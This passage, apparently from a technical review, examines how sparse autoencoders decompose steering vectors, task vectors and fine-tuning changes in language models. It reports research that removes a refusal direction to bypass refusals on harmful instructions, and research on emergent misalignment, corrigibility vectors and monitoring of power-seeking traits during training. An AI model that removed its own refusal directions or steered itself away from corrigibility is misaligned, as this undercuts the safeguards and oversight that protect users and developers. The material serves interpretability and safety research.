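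An SAE may represent a decrease in one concept as an increase in another. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so its coefficient in the steering vector should be negative. The SAE instead gave it a coefficient of 0.00 and gave a positive one to latent 3517, which was rarely active on either set. These two latents are the pair with a cosine of −0.82, and the error is the same as for latent 2 in the three-latent example. The SAE's output therefore shows the steering vector adding a concept that the model hardly used on these prompts, and omits the concept the vector removed.

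Near-opposite latents are common, at least among those that are often active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, gave each latent a score for how nearly opposite its closest partner is:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\right) \cdot \cos\!\left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\right)$$

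The score approaches 1 when two latents have encoder rows that point in opposite directions and decoder vectors that do the same. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers did not find any. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and in a TopK SAE on GPT-2. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ highest activations.

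*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically when an SAE learns pairs of latents with opposite directions. If a quantity is rarely present, the best SAE with non-negative coefficients gives it one latent. If the quantity varies on most inputs, the best such SAE gives it two, one for the positive half and one for the negative half. The pairs disappear when coefficients can be negative.

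Some of these pairs are probably harmless. If two latents are the two halves of one scale, less of the first means much the same thing as more of the second. The pair that Mayne and colleagues found is worse because latent 3517 did not act as the other half of a scale on these prompts. Sun and colleagues also found pairs in the middle layers whose meaning changes from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. No fixed label fits a latent in such a pair, whether it appears in a single state or in a difference between states.

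### Irrelevant latents that really are in the vector

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the two faults they identified may explain the irrelevant latents that earlier researchers saw. One of their examples is Conmy and Nanda's (2024) study of steering vectors in GPT-2 XL at Google DeepMind, reported in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, but the explanation does not fit that study well.

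The vector was the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" minus those on "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Conmy and Nanda looked at the latents active on the two prompts, allowing for cancellation between them. They found several latents for weddings, but also some that respond to spaces. The space latents reflected a real part of the vector, because the researchers had padded the shorter prompt with spaces to make the lengths match. The SAE's decomposition was therefore correct in this case, and it revealed a flaw in how the vector was made. Projecting two of the space directions out of the original vector gave a better trade-off between getting the model to mention weddings and damaging its predictions on ordinary text.

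Conmy and Nanda also tried to rebuild the vector from latents. Running both prompts through the SAE and subtracting the outputs gave a vector that steered notably worse at medium strengths and slightly better at high and low ones. Keeping only the positive prompt's interpretable latents, picked by hand, did much worse. When they started from the ten strongest latents at each position of the positive prompt, also including the top three or five latents active only on the negative prompt improved steering drastically. They were not sure why, since the first three seemed to concern the word "constantly". The improvement does fit the sign problem, because part of the original vector's effect came from what it subtracted.

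Their clearest success came from encoding a single activation rather than a difference. The original anger vector was "Anger" minus "Calm". They encoded the activation on "Anger" alone, took its strongest latent, and found that adding this one direction steered better than the whole vector. They did not think the SAE used for all of this was particularly good, as most of its 131,072 latents never became active.

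Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, tried the same kind of cleaning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made steering vectors for five behaviours from 50 prompt pairs each, encoded the two sides separately, and had a language model judge from the labels which of the more active latents were relevant. On average, it judged 104 latents irrelevant and about 8 relevant. Subtracting a weighted sum of the irrelevant directions from the steering vectors raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%.

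The gain is small, at nine more successes out of 250 test questions (50 per behaviour), and Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of the subtraction for each behaviour. But the success rate rose for all five behaviours, and it rose further, to 52.8%, when they instead added relevant latents that the 50 pairs had not brought out. A steering vector built from few examples may therefore contain much that is unrelated to the behaviour, all of which a perfect decomposition would list.

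### A direction the dictionary lacks

A third kind of failure does not depend on the encoder's bias or the sign of its outputs. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which they computed as the mean activation on 64 harmful instructions minus the mean on 64 harmless ones. To reconstruct it, they passed the activations for each instruction through the SAE before subtracting. The SAE's input was therefore never a difference, and latents could have negative coefficients in the reconstructed direction.

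Two SAEs had the same size, settings and amount of training text, but one was trained on the Pile, a collection consisting largely of web text and documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. On chat data, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance in activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. Even with refitted coefficients, it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

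The strongest latents were also easier to interpret in the chat SAE. Of the top three, two were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third, which had a negative coefficient, was active at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE's top three included a latent for newlines, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE latent closest to the refusal direction was active on mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb", wherever they occurred. Kissane and colleagues think that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that an SAE with only 32,768 latents does not learn one for them.

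Removing the chat latent's direction from the model bypassed refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly more often than removing the refusal direction that the latent came from.

Kissane and colleagues used two more SAEs to test whether the key is to train the SAE on the chat model instead of the base model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile. They worked with one small model and one SAE architecture, and trained a single SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere. There is also a sign of the same problem in Gemma 2 2B. The project began when Krzyzanowski found that a Gemma Scope SAE trained on pre-training data needed many latents to represent that model's refusal direction.

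The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used also came from the base model and its pre-training data, so it may lack some of the directions that make up corrigibility, in addition to the two faults they found. They did not measure how well the SAE rebuilds the vector when it encodes the two sides separately, which would distinguish a missing direction from the other faults. If the error is still large, no choice of signs or biases will help, and the dictionary needs different training data or more latents.

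A direction missing from an SAE also harms readings of single states. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, a task that involved no subtraction. The team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result.

### Other SAE designs

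The bias problem should occur in any SAE whose encoder corrects for a typical activation, as most SAEs in use do. JumpReLU's thresholds do little to prevent it. In the SAE that Mayne and colleagues used, they ranged from 1.12 to 9.86, while the zero vector gave latent 4888 a score of 89. TopK SAEs have no such thresholds, but their usual encoder, as given in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), also subtracts the decoder bias from its input, so a zero vector can still activate up to $k$ latents. How badly this distorts a reading depends on the sizes of the biases and of the difference. Testing the SAE on a zero vector needs no prompts and takes seconds, so there is little reason to skip it before reading a difference directly.

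*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) offers a more specific remedy for the sign problem, which is to keep the $k$ scores that are largest in absolute value, whether positive or negative. One latent can then cover both ends of a scale, as in the paper's example of a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

AbsTopK still has an encoder bias. In the three-latent example above, A − B had raw scores of −2, 1.6 and 10, and the true answer was −2 on latent 1. With $k = 1$, AbsTopK would keep the 10, which comes entirely from the bias. If we add the constant $b$ back first, the scores become −2, 1.6 and 0, and AbsTopK keeps the −2. An ordinary TopK encoder would keep the 1.6 even after $b$ is added back, so the example needs both the bias correction and selection by absolute value.

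Studies disagree on whether allowing negative coefficients worsens reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models and found that AbsTopK, which allows negative coefficients, had lower error than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK had higher error than TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues steered models with their latents but did not decompose steering vectors into them, so the predicted advantage for interpreting differences between model states remains untested.

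*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains an SAE on steering vectors themselves. It drops the decoder bias and does not centre the data, so a reconstruction is a sum of directions, without adding back a bias or mean. The coefficients are still non-negative, so a concept that some vectors add and others remove needs two directions.

Most researchers who want to steer with SAE latents now avoid encoding the steering vector directly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the usual procedure as encoding the positive and negative prompts and then scoring each latent by how its activity differs between them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) still encodes a refusal direction directly, but it also ranks latents by how well their decoder directions align with the vector and by how much their activity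 differs between refusals and wrong answers. Most of the latents it identifies concern tone, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one produces the refusal's opening word, typically "As", and the causal effect comes from that word.

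## Can better coefficients be found in the same dictionary?

Most of the trouble with encoding a difference comes from the encoder's bias and non-negative outputs. The dictionary is only a matrix $D$ of directions, so one can keep the directions and find the coefficients another way.

Which coefficients are better depends on what they are for. Researchers have looked for coefficients that rebuild the vector, coefficients that reproduce its effect on the model's behaviour, and a record of which latents changed between two sets of prompts. These aims can give different answers, even for the same vector and dictionary.

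### Rebuilding the vector

The most direct approach is to look for a short sum of directions that comes close to the vector $v$:

$$\min_z \lVert v - Dz \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero coefficients}$$

A team at Google DeepMind tried this with SAE dictionaries in 2024. They called it inference-time optimisation, because it works out the coefficients afresh for each vector. Trying every set of $k$ latents would take far too long, so they used a greedy algorithm, gradient pursuit:

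1. Start with no latents. The residual $r$, which is the part of $v$ still to explain, is then $v$ itself.
2. Take the dot product of $r$ with every direction in the dictionary, and add the latent with the largest one.
3. Adjust the coefficients of all the latents chosen so far, by one step along the gradient $g = D_S^\top r$, where $D_S$ holds the chosen directions. The best step length is $(r \cdot c)/(c \cdot c)$, with $c = D_S\, g$.
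4. Recompute $r$ and go back to step 2, until there are $k$ latents.

Step 3 is there because the directions overlap, so a new latent may take over part of what an earlier one was covering.

This procedure doesn't use the encoder's weights or bias, so it avoids the bias problem. A vector of zeros gets coefficients of zero, and doubling $v$ doubles every coefficient. The decoder bias has already cancelled in a steering vector, but one should subtract it from an in-context task vector before fitting.

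The objective allows negative coefficients. The DeepMind version excluded them by considering only positive dot products and resetting any negative coefficient to zero. This makes sense for single states, but for differences it brings back the sign problem. In the three-latent example, A − B was (−2, 0, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are −2, 1.6 and 0. A version that compares absolute values picks latent 1, gives it a coefficient of −2 and leaves no error. The non-negative version removes the false reading on latent 3 but not the one on latent 2. It gives latent 2 a coefficient of 1.6 and stops with 36% of the squared length unexplained, because no direction has a positive dot product with the remainder.

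Mayne and colleagues consider the sign problem the more fundamental of the two. Even with a signed fit, only the original states show whether one latent decreased or its opposite increased.

A signed fit can still work well. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a model that takes images as well as text. They made steering vectors by subtracting the mean activation on one class of image from the mean on another, so that adding a vector might make the model describe a picture of a chicken as a pizza. They then fitted SAE directions to these vectors by gradient descent, rewarding high cosine similarity and penalising the number of latents. Fewer than 100 latents gave a good approximation, far fewer than for random vectors, and a sum of 20 steered about as well as the original vector.

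The signs also made sense. Latents with positive coefficients were active on images of the class being added, and latents with negative coefficients were active on images of the class being removed. This is better evidence than the steering result, because the fit used only the averaged vector, while the check used individual images. But object classes are probably an easy case, because each has its own visible features and the SAE was trained on captioned images.

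Results for behaviours are more mixed. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a 2024 study mostly of the small model Phi-3 Mini, used gradient pursuit on both kinds of vector. For refusal, it found two latents that looked relevant, one of them more active on apologies. For sycophancy, a fit with three latents gave one for answers that were sometimes wrong, one that seemed to respond to repeated phrases and one for multiple-choice answers. Their sum steered less effectively than the original vector. The researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced sycophancy steering at all on Gemma and Gemma 2.

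A failure like this may occur because the dictionary lacks the direction, or because the vector consists of many small parts and a sum of only a few dictionary elements can't approximate it well.

A stronger search than the encoder may also add latents that improve the fit but mean nothing to the model, since a transformer is unlikely to read its own activations step by step in this way. On ordinary activations, the DeepMind team found that gradient pursuit and the encoder mostly agreed on strongly active latents but hardly at all on weak ones. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit, a simpler relative of gradient pursuit that leaves earlier coefficients unchanged, into the SAE's own encoder. This removes part of the mismatch, because the dictionary is trained with the same search that is later used to find its coefficients.

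### Rebuilding the effect

In-context task vectors were harder to decompose with an SAE. When Kharlapenko and colleagues encoded them directly in Gemma 1 2B, the SAE returned more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had a noticeably weaker effect than the original vector. The project had begun on Phi-3 Mini. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 post, reports that reconstruction in that model almost completely destroyed the effect of the English-to-Spanish translation vector.

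Gradient pursuit with 5 or 20 latents also fell short. The post suggests this is because of "dense" latents, which are active on most tokens. An in-context task vector keeps what its states have in common, including these latents, and in some cases the 30 or so largest latents were all dense. Gradient pursuit selects the largest components first, so it can fill all 20 places with dense latents before it reaches any related to the task.

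Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore stopped trying to match the vector and tried to match what it does. Their method, task vector cleaning, works as follows:

1. Average the activations at the arrow tokens of prompts with 16 examples each, and encode the average with the SAE. This gives the starting coefficients $\theta$.
2. Decode $\theta$ into a vector and add it at the arrow in a batch of 24 prompts that contain no examples.
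3. Measure the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$, which is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability.
4. Change $\theta$ by gradient descent so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

5. Stop once the number of active latents has stayed the same for 50 steps.

The last term penalizes the sum of the coefficients' sizes, so a latent is kept only if it improves the answers enough to outweigh its penalty. On Gemma 1 2B, the whole process takes about 40 seconds per task.

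In tests on Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 with SAEs of several sizes, cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active latents while keeping the vector's effect. It nearly always beat gradient pursuit. That comparison is not quite fair, because cleaning trains on the quantity the researchers measured and gradient pursuit does not. They did, however, test on separate word pairs.

The surviving latents were much easier to interpret. Many are what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution latents, which in ordinary text are active just before a task is completed. The antonym latent, for instance, is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before "cold". On prompts with examples, 89.8% of these latents' activation fell on the arrow tokens, 6.5% on the outputs and 3.2% on the inputs. Some activity on the arrows was inevitable because the vectors came from those tokens, but a dense latent would have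 been active across the whole prompt.

When added on their own, most of these latents helped with one task or a few related ones. Translation from English was an exception. Several target languages shared one latent for translating into a foreign language, and the cleaned vectors combined this latent with others that were active on foreign text.

The researchers also found task-detection latents one layer before the execution latents, with 96.8% of their activation on the output tokens, where an example has just been completed. Removing the detection directions while holding the attention patterns fixed substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution latents for most tasks, though the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" form. This test used no steering vector, so it is good evidence that the model uses these latents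 when it learns a task from examples.

### Is the cleaned vector still the same vector?

It is much less clear that the cleaned coefficients describe the original in-context task vector. The 2024 post rates the method's faithfulness to it as "low", and its results support that rating. Cleaned vectors often did better than the originals. For example, cleaning a vector made from single-word translations from English to Spanish lowered its loss on whole sentences from 18.1 to 14.7. Cleaned vectors also worked in earlier layers, where the originals did not. When the researchers averaged activations at the output tokens instead of the arrows, the resulting vectors usually had no effect, but their cleaned versions often did. If the cleaned coefficients described those vectors accurately, the cleaned versions should usually have had no effect either.

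The starting coefficients limit what cleaning can find. Random ones failed, and the post describes the search as restricted to the 10 to 100 dimensions spanned by the latents the SAE selected. Cleaning can drop those latents or change their strengths, but it does not add any that the encoder missed. This would be a serious drawback for steering vectors. For example, the encoder wrongly left latent 14004 at zero in the corrigibility vector, so the search would never include it.

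The cleaned vectors do seem to work the way ordinary in-context task vectors do. After adding a cleaned vector from layer 4, the researchers found many of the latents that make up an ordinary task vector at layer 18. So cleaning can show which latents are enough to start the task, even when it does not show what the original vector contained.

The two can come apart because behaviour depends on only part of a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set this out for small interventions. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the output logits by about $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, then

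$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Such a $v_0$ exists only if $J$ has a lower rank than the activation has dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it usually does, at least approximately.

An approximate $v_0$ is enough for cleaning. Suppose $v = 3d_1 + 4d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $d_2$ hardly affects the answers. The penalty on $\theta$ then removes $d_2$. The cleaned vector, $3d_1$, keeps nearly all of the effect but loses 64% of the original's squared length. This is fine if we want to know what affects the answers on this task, but not if we want to know what the vector contains, because $d_2$ might matter on other prompts. Comparing the cleaned vector with the original would reveal the loss.

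Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support the general point less firmly than their algebra does. They made steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and added random perpendicular vectors of length 1. The trait scores changed by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible. But a perturbation of length 1 would barely change the direction of a steering vector of length 10, so the result means little without the steering vectors' lengths. They also compared each steering vector with the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations, which would also happen if both vectors had very little effect.

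Image generation provides a cleaner example. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares vectors built from SAE latents with vectors built without an SAE, for edits such as adding a smile. Both methods produce working edits, but the cosine similarities between their vectors are close to zero. If two nearly perpendicular vectors can produce the same edit, the fact that a vector works does not show what it contains.

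### Subtracting the coefficients of the states

For a steering vector, one usually still has the prompts it came from, and then there is no need to fit anything. One encodes every state separately, averages the coefficients over each set of prompts and subtracts:

$$z_v = \overline{f(h_+)} - \overline{f(h_-)}$$

Mayne and colleagues proposed this at the end of their study to avoid both the bias problem and the sign problem, though it introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. They suggest that $Dz_v$ could serve as an interpretation of the steering vector $v$ if it had the same properties. Steering equally well would be too weak a test of that, for the reasons above, but the distance between $Dz_v$ and $v$ is also easy to compute.

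In at least one case, refusal in Phi-3 Mini, encoding the states and subtracting gave the largest coefficients to the same two latents that gradient pursuit had picked. A third algorithm picked them too. The agreement is reassuring because fitting the vector and encoding the states go wrong in different ways. But both methods use the same dictionary, so neither would reveal a direction missing from it.

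Methods for steering with SAEs usually keep only some of the latents. The version that *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* presents as standard also changes the coefficients. It weights each chosen latent by its mean activation on whichever set of prompts, positive or negative, activates it more. A latent that averages 10 on the positive prompts and 8 on the negative ones gets a coefficient of 10, though it contributes only 2 to the difference. This may be fine for steering, but the result is no longer a decomposition of the steering vector.

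How well it steers depends heavily on which latents one keeps. The study compared four ways of choosing them with an ordinary steering vector. These are the success rates, in per cent, for changing the sentiment of a text:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Latents that differ most in mean activation | 59.7 | 46.9 |
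| Latents that differ most in how often they are active | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Latents that differ in both | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| Latents most informative about the behaviour | 65.6 | 44.4 |

The last method was by far the best on Llama but the worst of the four on Gemma. On another task, where the model must choose between conflicting sources of knowledge, the ordinary steering vector slightly outperformed all four on Gemma, though by no more than the usual variation between runs.

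As the number of latents kept grew from 100, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. The researchers also tested 32 sets that each combined the 50 highest-ranked latents with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets beat the top 100. The researchers attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar latents and only some of them score highly. Adding similar latents to the selection improved success in every comparison, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

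*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) presents a newer method that chooses latents and coefficients together. The method records how often each latent is active on a set of target texts and on a set of starting texts. It then looks for a vector $Dz$ that makes the pattern on the starting texts as similar as possible to the pattern on the target texts. To predict how a vector $v$ would change the pattern, it uses $W_{\mathrm{enc}}v$, which omits the bias that the encoder would add. It adds latents one at a time and solves for their signed coefficients, much as gradient pursuit does, and it rejects any latent that would take the model too far from general text.

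Morise tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ask a question about a topic. Only the steering determined the kind of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge model found the intended kind more than 90% of the time for four of the seven kinds, and about 60 to 70% of the time for the other three. On six of the seven kinds, the method beat a baseline that selects latents by contrast. This test has no original vector to interpret, and Morise doubts that choosing latents for their interpretability is the best way to steer.

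Conversely, a latent that clearly differs between two sets of prompts may have little influence. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) took the 300 latents that best separated safety-related requests from neutral text and discarded those that barely changed the model's output. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, only 75 remained. They then added each remaining latent at increasing strength to find the point at which the model refused 10 percentage points more often. In a layer of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 latents never produced this increase within the range tested, and the others needed strengths between 2 and 10. In a late layer of the 9B model, 46 of 100 never produced it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 300 did.

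Part of the variation came from the dictionary's geometry. Latents with many similar neighbours tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that adding $\alpha$ units of one direction also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along any direction at cosine $c$ to it, so the neighbours of a latent in a crowded region add to its effect. The size of a coefficient, even a correct one, is therefore a poor guide to how much that latent contributes to a steering vector's effect.

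## Does a dictionary learned on the original model describe what fine-tuning changed?

To study fine-tuning, one can use the original model's SAE on both models: run the same text through each, encode the two activations separately and subtract the coefficients. Because the SAE is the same both times, its constant cancels:

$$h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{base}} = D(z^{\mathrm{ft}} - z^{\mathrm{base}}) + (e^{\mathrm{ft}} - e^{\mathrm{base}})$$

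This avoids the bias and sign problems, and it takes very little work if someone has already published an SAE for the original model. The risk is in the last bracket, because the dictionary was trained on the original model. Anything new in the fine-tuned model that the dictionary cannot express ends up in $e^{\mathrm{ft}}$, where no latent will show it.

### How well SAEs transfer

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, replaced activations in the middle of a chat model with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. On text from the Pile, this raised the prediction loss of Mistral-7B's chat version from 1.70 to 1.80. An SAE trained on the chat model itself did only slightly better, raising the loss to 1.78. The base SAE also transferred well on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and Lieberum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Gemma Scope. Transfer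 failed on the first generation of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. It also failed on tokens whose activations have abnormally large norms, such as the beginning-of-text token.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, ran a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They inserted two SAEs into the instruction-tuned version, one trained on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned model. At five layers from 1 to 23, the two had nearly the same effect on the loss. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss more, and the gap was large when the model was answering instructions. They suggest that the base dictionary lacks directions that instruction tuning relies on at that depth.

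### A good score can hide the change

The base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations less well than the loss on Mistral suggests. It explained 60.9% of their variance, whereas the chat model's own SAE explained 69.2%. Those eight points of variance hardly affected the prediction of ordinary text, but they could still include much of what makes the chat model different.

Even explained variance is a poor measure of whether an SAE captures a small change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a logic task and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between layer 7 activations before and after fine-tuning. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, of which the SAE misses 10. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular vector that lowers the cosine to 0.996, that vector has a squared length of about 0.8. An SAE that missed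 it completely would leave 10.8 out of 100.8 unexplained, raising the unexplained share from 10% to 10.7%. Most researchers would still say the SAE had transferred.

Transfer scores therefore mainly measure how well the SAE describes what the two models share. The score improves as fine-tuning changes less, whether or not the SAE covers the change. Transfer scores are also averages over tokens, so a new direction that matters on one token in a thousand barely affects them.

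### Personas that the dictionary already contained

The clearest success with a dictionary learned on the original model is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics too. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the study's method as two steps. The researchers first select the latents whose activations differ most between the models before and after fine-tuning. They then generate many answers while steering with those latents, to find which latents affect the behaviour.

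Several of the latents they found represented misaligned characters. One, the "toxic persona" latent, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Steering towards its direction produced misalignment, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares the misaligned models with control models and finds that other latents had become less active, many of them related to explanation and advice. The latent whose activity fell most, which the paper calls an "assistant persona" latent, was also the most effective at reversing the misalignment. Steering with it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

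A dictionary learned before the fine-tuning could work here because the fine-tuning seems to have used something the model already represented. Pretraining text contains many villains and cynics, so representing them would have helped the model predict that text, and the SAE had examples to learn from. The steering results show that these latents strongly affect misalignment, but not how much of the total change they account for.

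### A base dictionary on a larger change

In June 2025 another group of researchers tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 2B to find out what turns the base model into a chat model. For each latent of a base-model SAE, they computed its coefficients on the chat model and measured how strongly its contribution was present in each model's activations. They counted a latent as chat-specific if its contribution was present in the chat model and nearly absent from the base model.

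They could not make sense of the chat-specific latents that came out. They offered several possible reasons:

- The chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends, may have disturbed the activation patterns.
- They had not filtered the latents by their effect on behaviour, as OpenAI had.
- The difference between a base model and a chat model may be too large for the method.
- Their SAE may have had too few latents or too little training.
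- They had trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, while OpenAI had used pretraining text only.

They did not test these explanations separately. But when they trained an SAE on the chat model's own activations and applied the same measure, the chat-specific latents were highly interpretable. The measure was therefore probably not the main problem.

In OpenAI's study, both models were already chat models and the fine-tuning was narrow, so an old dictionary had much less to miss.

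### What enters the encoder when drift is turned into directions

Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logic, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The study then applied Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, made for the model as it was before this fine-tuning, at layers 7, 13 and 22.

The simplest comparison is to encode the activations from before and after fine-tuning with the dictionary and take the cosine between the two lists of coefficients. For the logic task at layer 22, this cosine was 0.557, while the cosine between the activations themselves was 0.960. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large shift in meaning.

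Some of this gap probably comes from the default component. Both activations contain it, which raises their cosine, while the encoder corrects for it. If it made up 90% of each activation's squared length, an overall cosine of 0.96 would mean a cosine of only 0.6 for the rest, since $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. Chopra does not report the default component's size, or how far a random change of the same length would move the coefficients, so the 0.557 is hard to interpret.

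The main analysis looks for directions of drift:

1. Subtract the old activations from the new ones at every token position, which gives a matrix $\Delta$ with one row per token.
2. Subtract the average row from every row.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions $v_i$ along which the rows vary most.
4. Add one direction at a time to 500 of the original model's activations: $\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon_i v_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is one standard deviation of the drift along $v_i$.
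5. Encode $h$ and $\tilde{h}$, and count the latents that switch on or off.

The encoder therefore receives a whole activation with a small change added, rather than the difference alone, and latents can switch off as well as on. For these reasons, the two faults that Mayne and colleagues found do not apply.

Step 2 removes the average drift, which is the vector most other methods are designed to read. If fine-tuning shifted every token by the same amount in the same direction, this analysis would find nothing. Singular value decomposition also does not determine the sign of each $v_i$, but only one sign goes into the encoder, and the opposite sign could switch different latents. Finally, counting switches ignores the size of the change, so a latent that falls from 50 to 20 does not count, while one that slips just below its threshold does.

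Chopra also computes the cosine between each $v_i$ and the decoder directions. This doesn't use the encoder and allows negative values, but a high cosine with one latent may only reflect that latent's overlap with another.

The study's most striking claim is that refusal training changes early layers more than late ones, unlike the other three tasks. The evidence is that 30 latents switched at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra kept the top ten latents for each direction that had an unusually high number of switches, so these counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Similarly, the finding that 40% of the switched latents at layer 22 concerned code after training on logic is based on four latents out of ten. The procedure is reasonable, but these results are based on too little data to conclude much about fine-tuning.

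### Seven directions against 256 latents

If the aim is to notice emergent misalignment during training, a full dictionary may be unnecessary. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, made steering vectors for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from the model before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint $k$ they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured the movement along each trait direction $d_t$:

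$$\Delta s_t = \bar{h}^{(k)} \cdot d_t - \bar{h}^{(0)} \cdot d_t = (\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}) \cdot d_t$$

A dot product is linear, so it makes no difference whether one subtracts before or after taking it. The encoder's problems cannot arise.

A regression model then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The researchers tested it on 468 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on datasets that the regression had not used. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The best version that used the coefficients of a frozen SAE as input missed 31.8% and wrongly flagged 19.9%.

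This is weak evidence against SAEs in general. The SAE had only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 entries, and it was trained for a few seconds on a small sample. The regression had only about 156 checkpoints per model to learn from, fewer than its number of inputs. The choice of regression also explains part of the gap. With the linear regression that worked best for the SAE, using the seven traits gave 16.6% misses and 21.1% false alarms.

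Nghiem and colleagues also gave the SAE averages. They encoded the mean activation from before fine-tuning and the mean from after, then subtracted. That is the right order, but encoding an average is not the same as encoding each prompt and averaging the coefficients. Suppose a latent has a raw score of 10 on one prompt in ten and −5 on the others. The SAE sets negative scores to zero, so the latent's average coefficient is 1. But its average score is −3.5, so encoding the average gives zero.

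A more informative comparison replaced the traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, which missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, while seven random directions missed 43.9%. The traits therefore carry information about this kind of fine-tuning. Because they come from the original model, the result supports the view that emergent misalignment moves a model along directions it already has.

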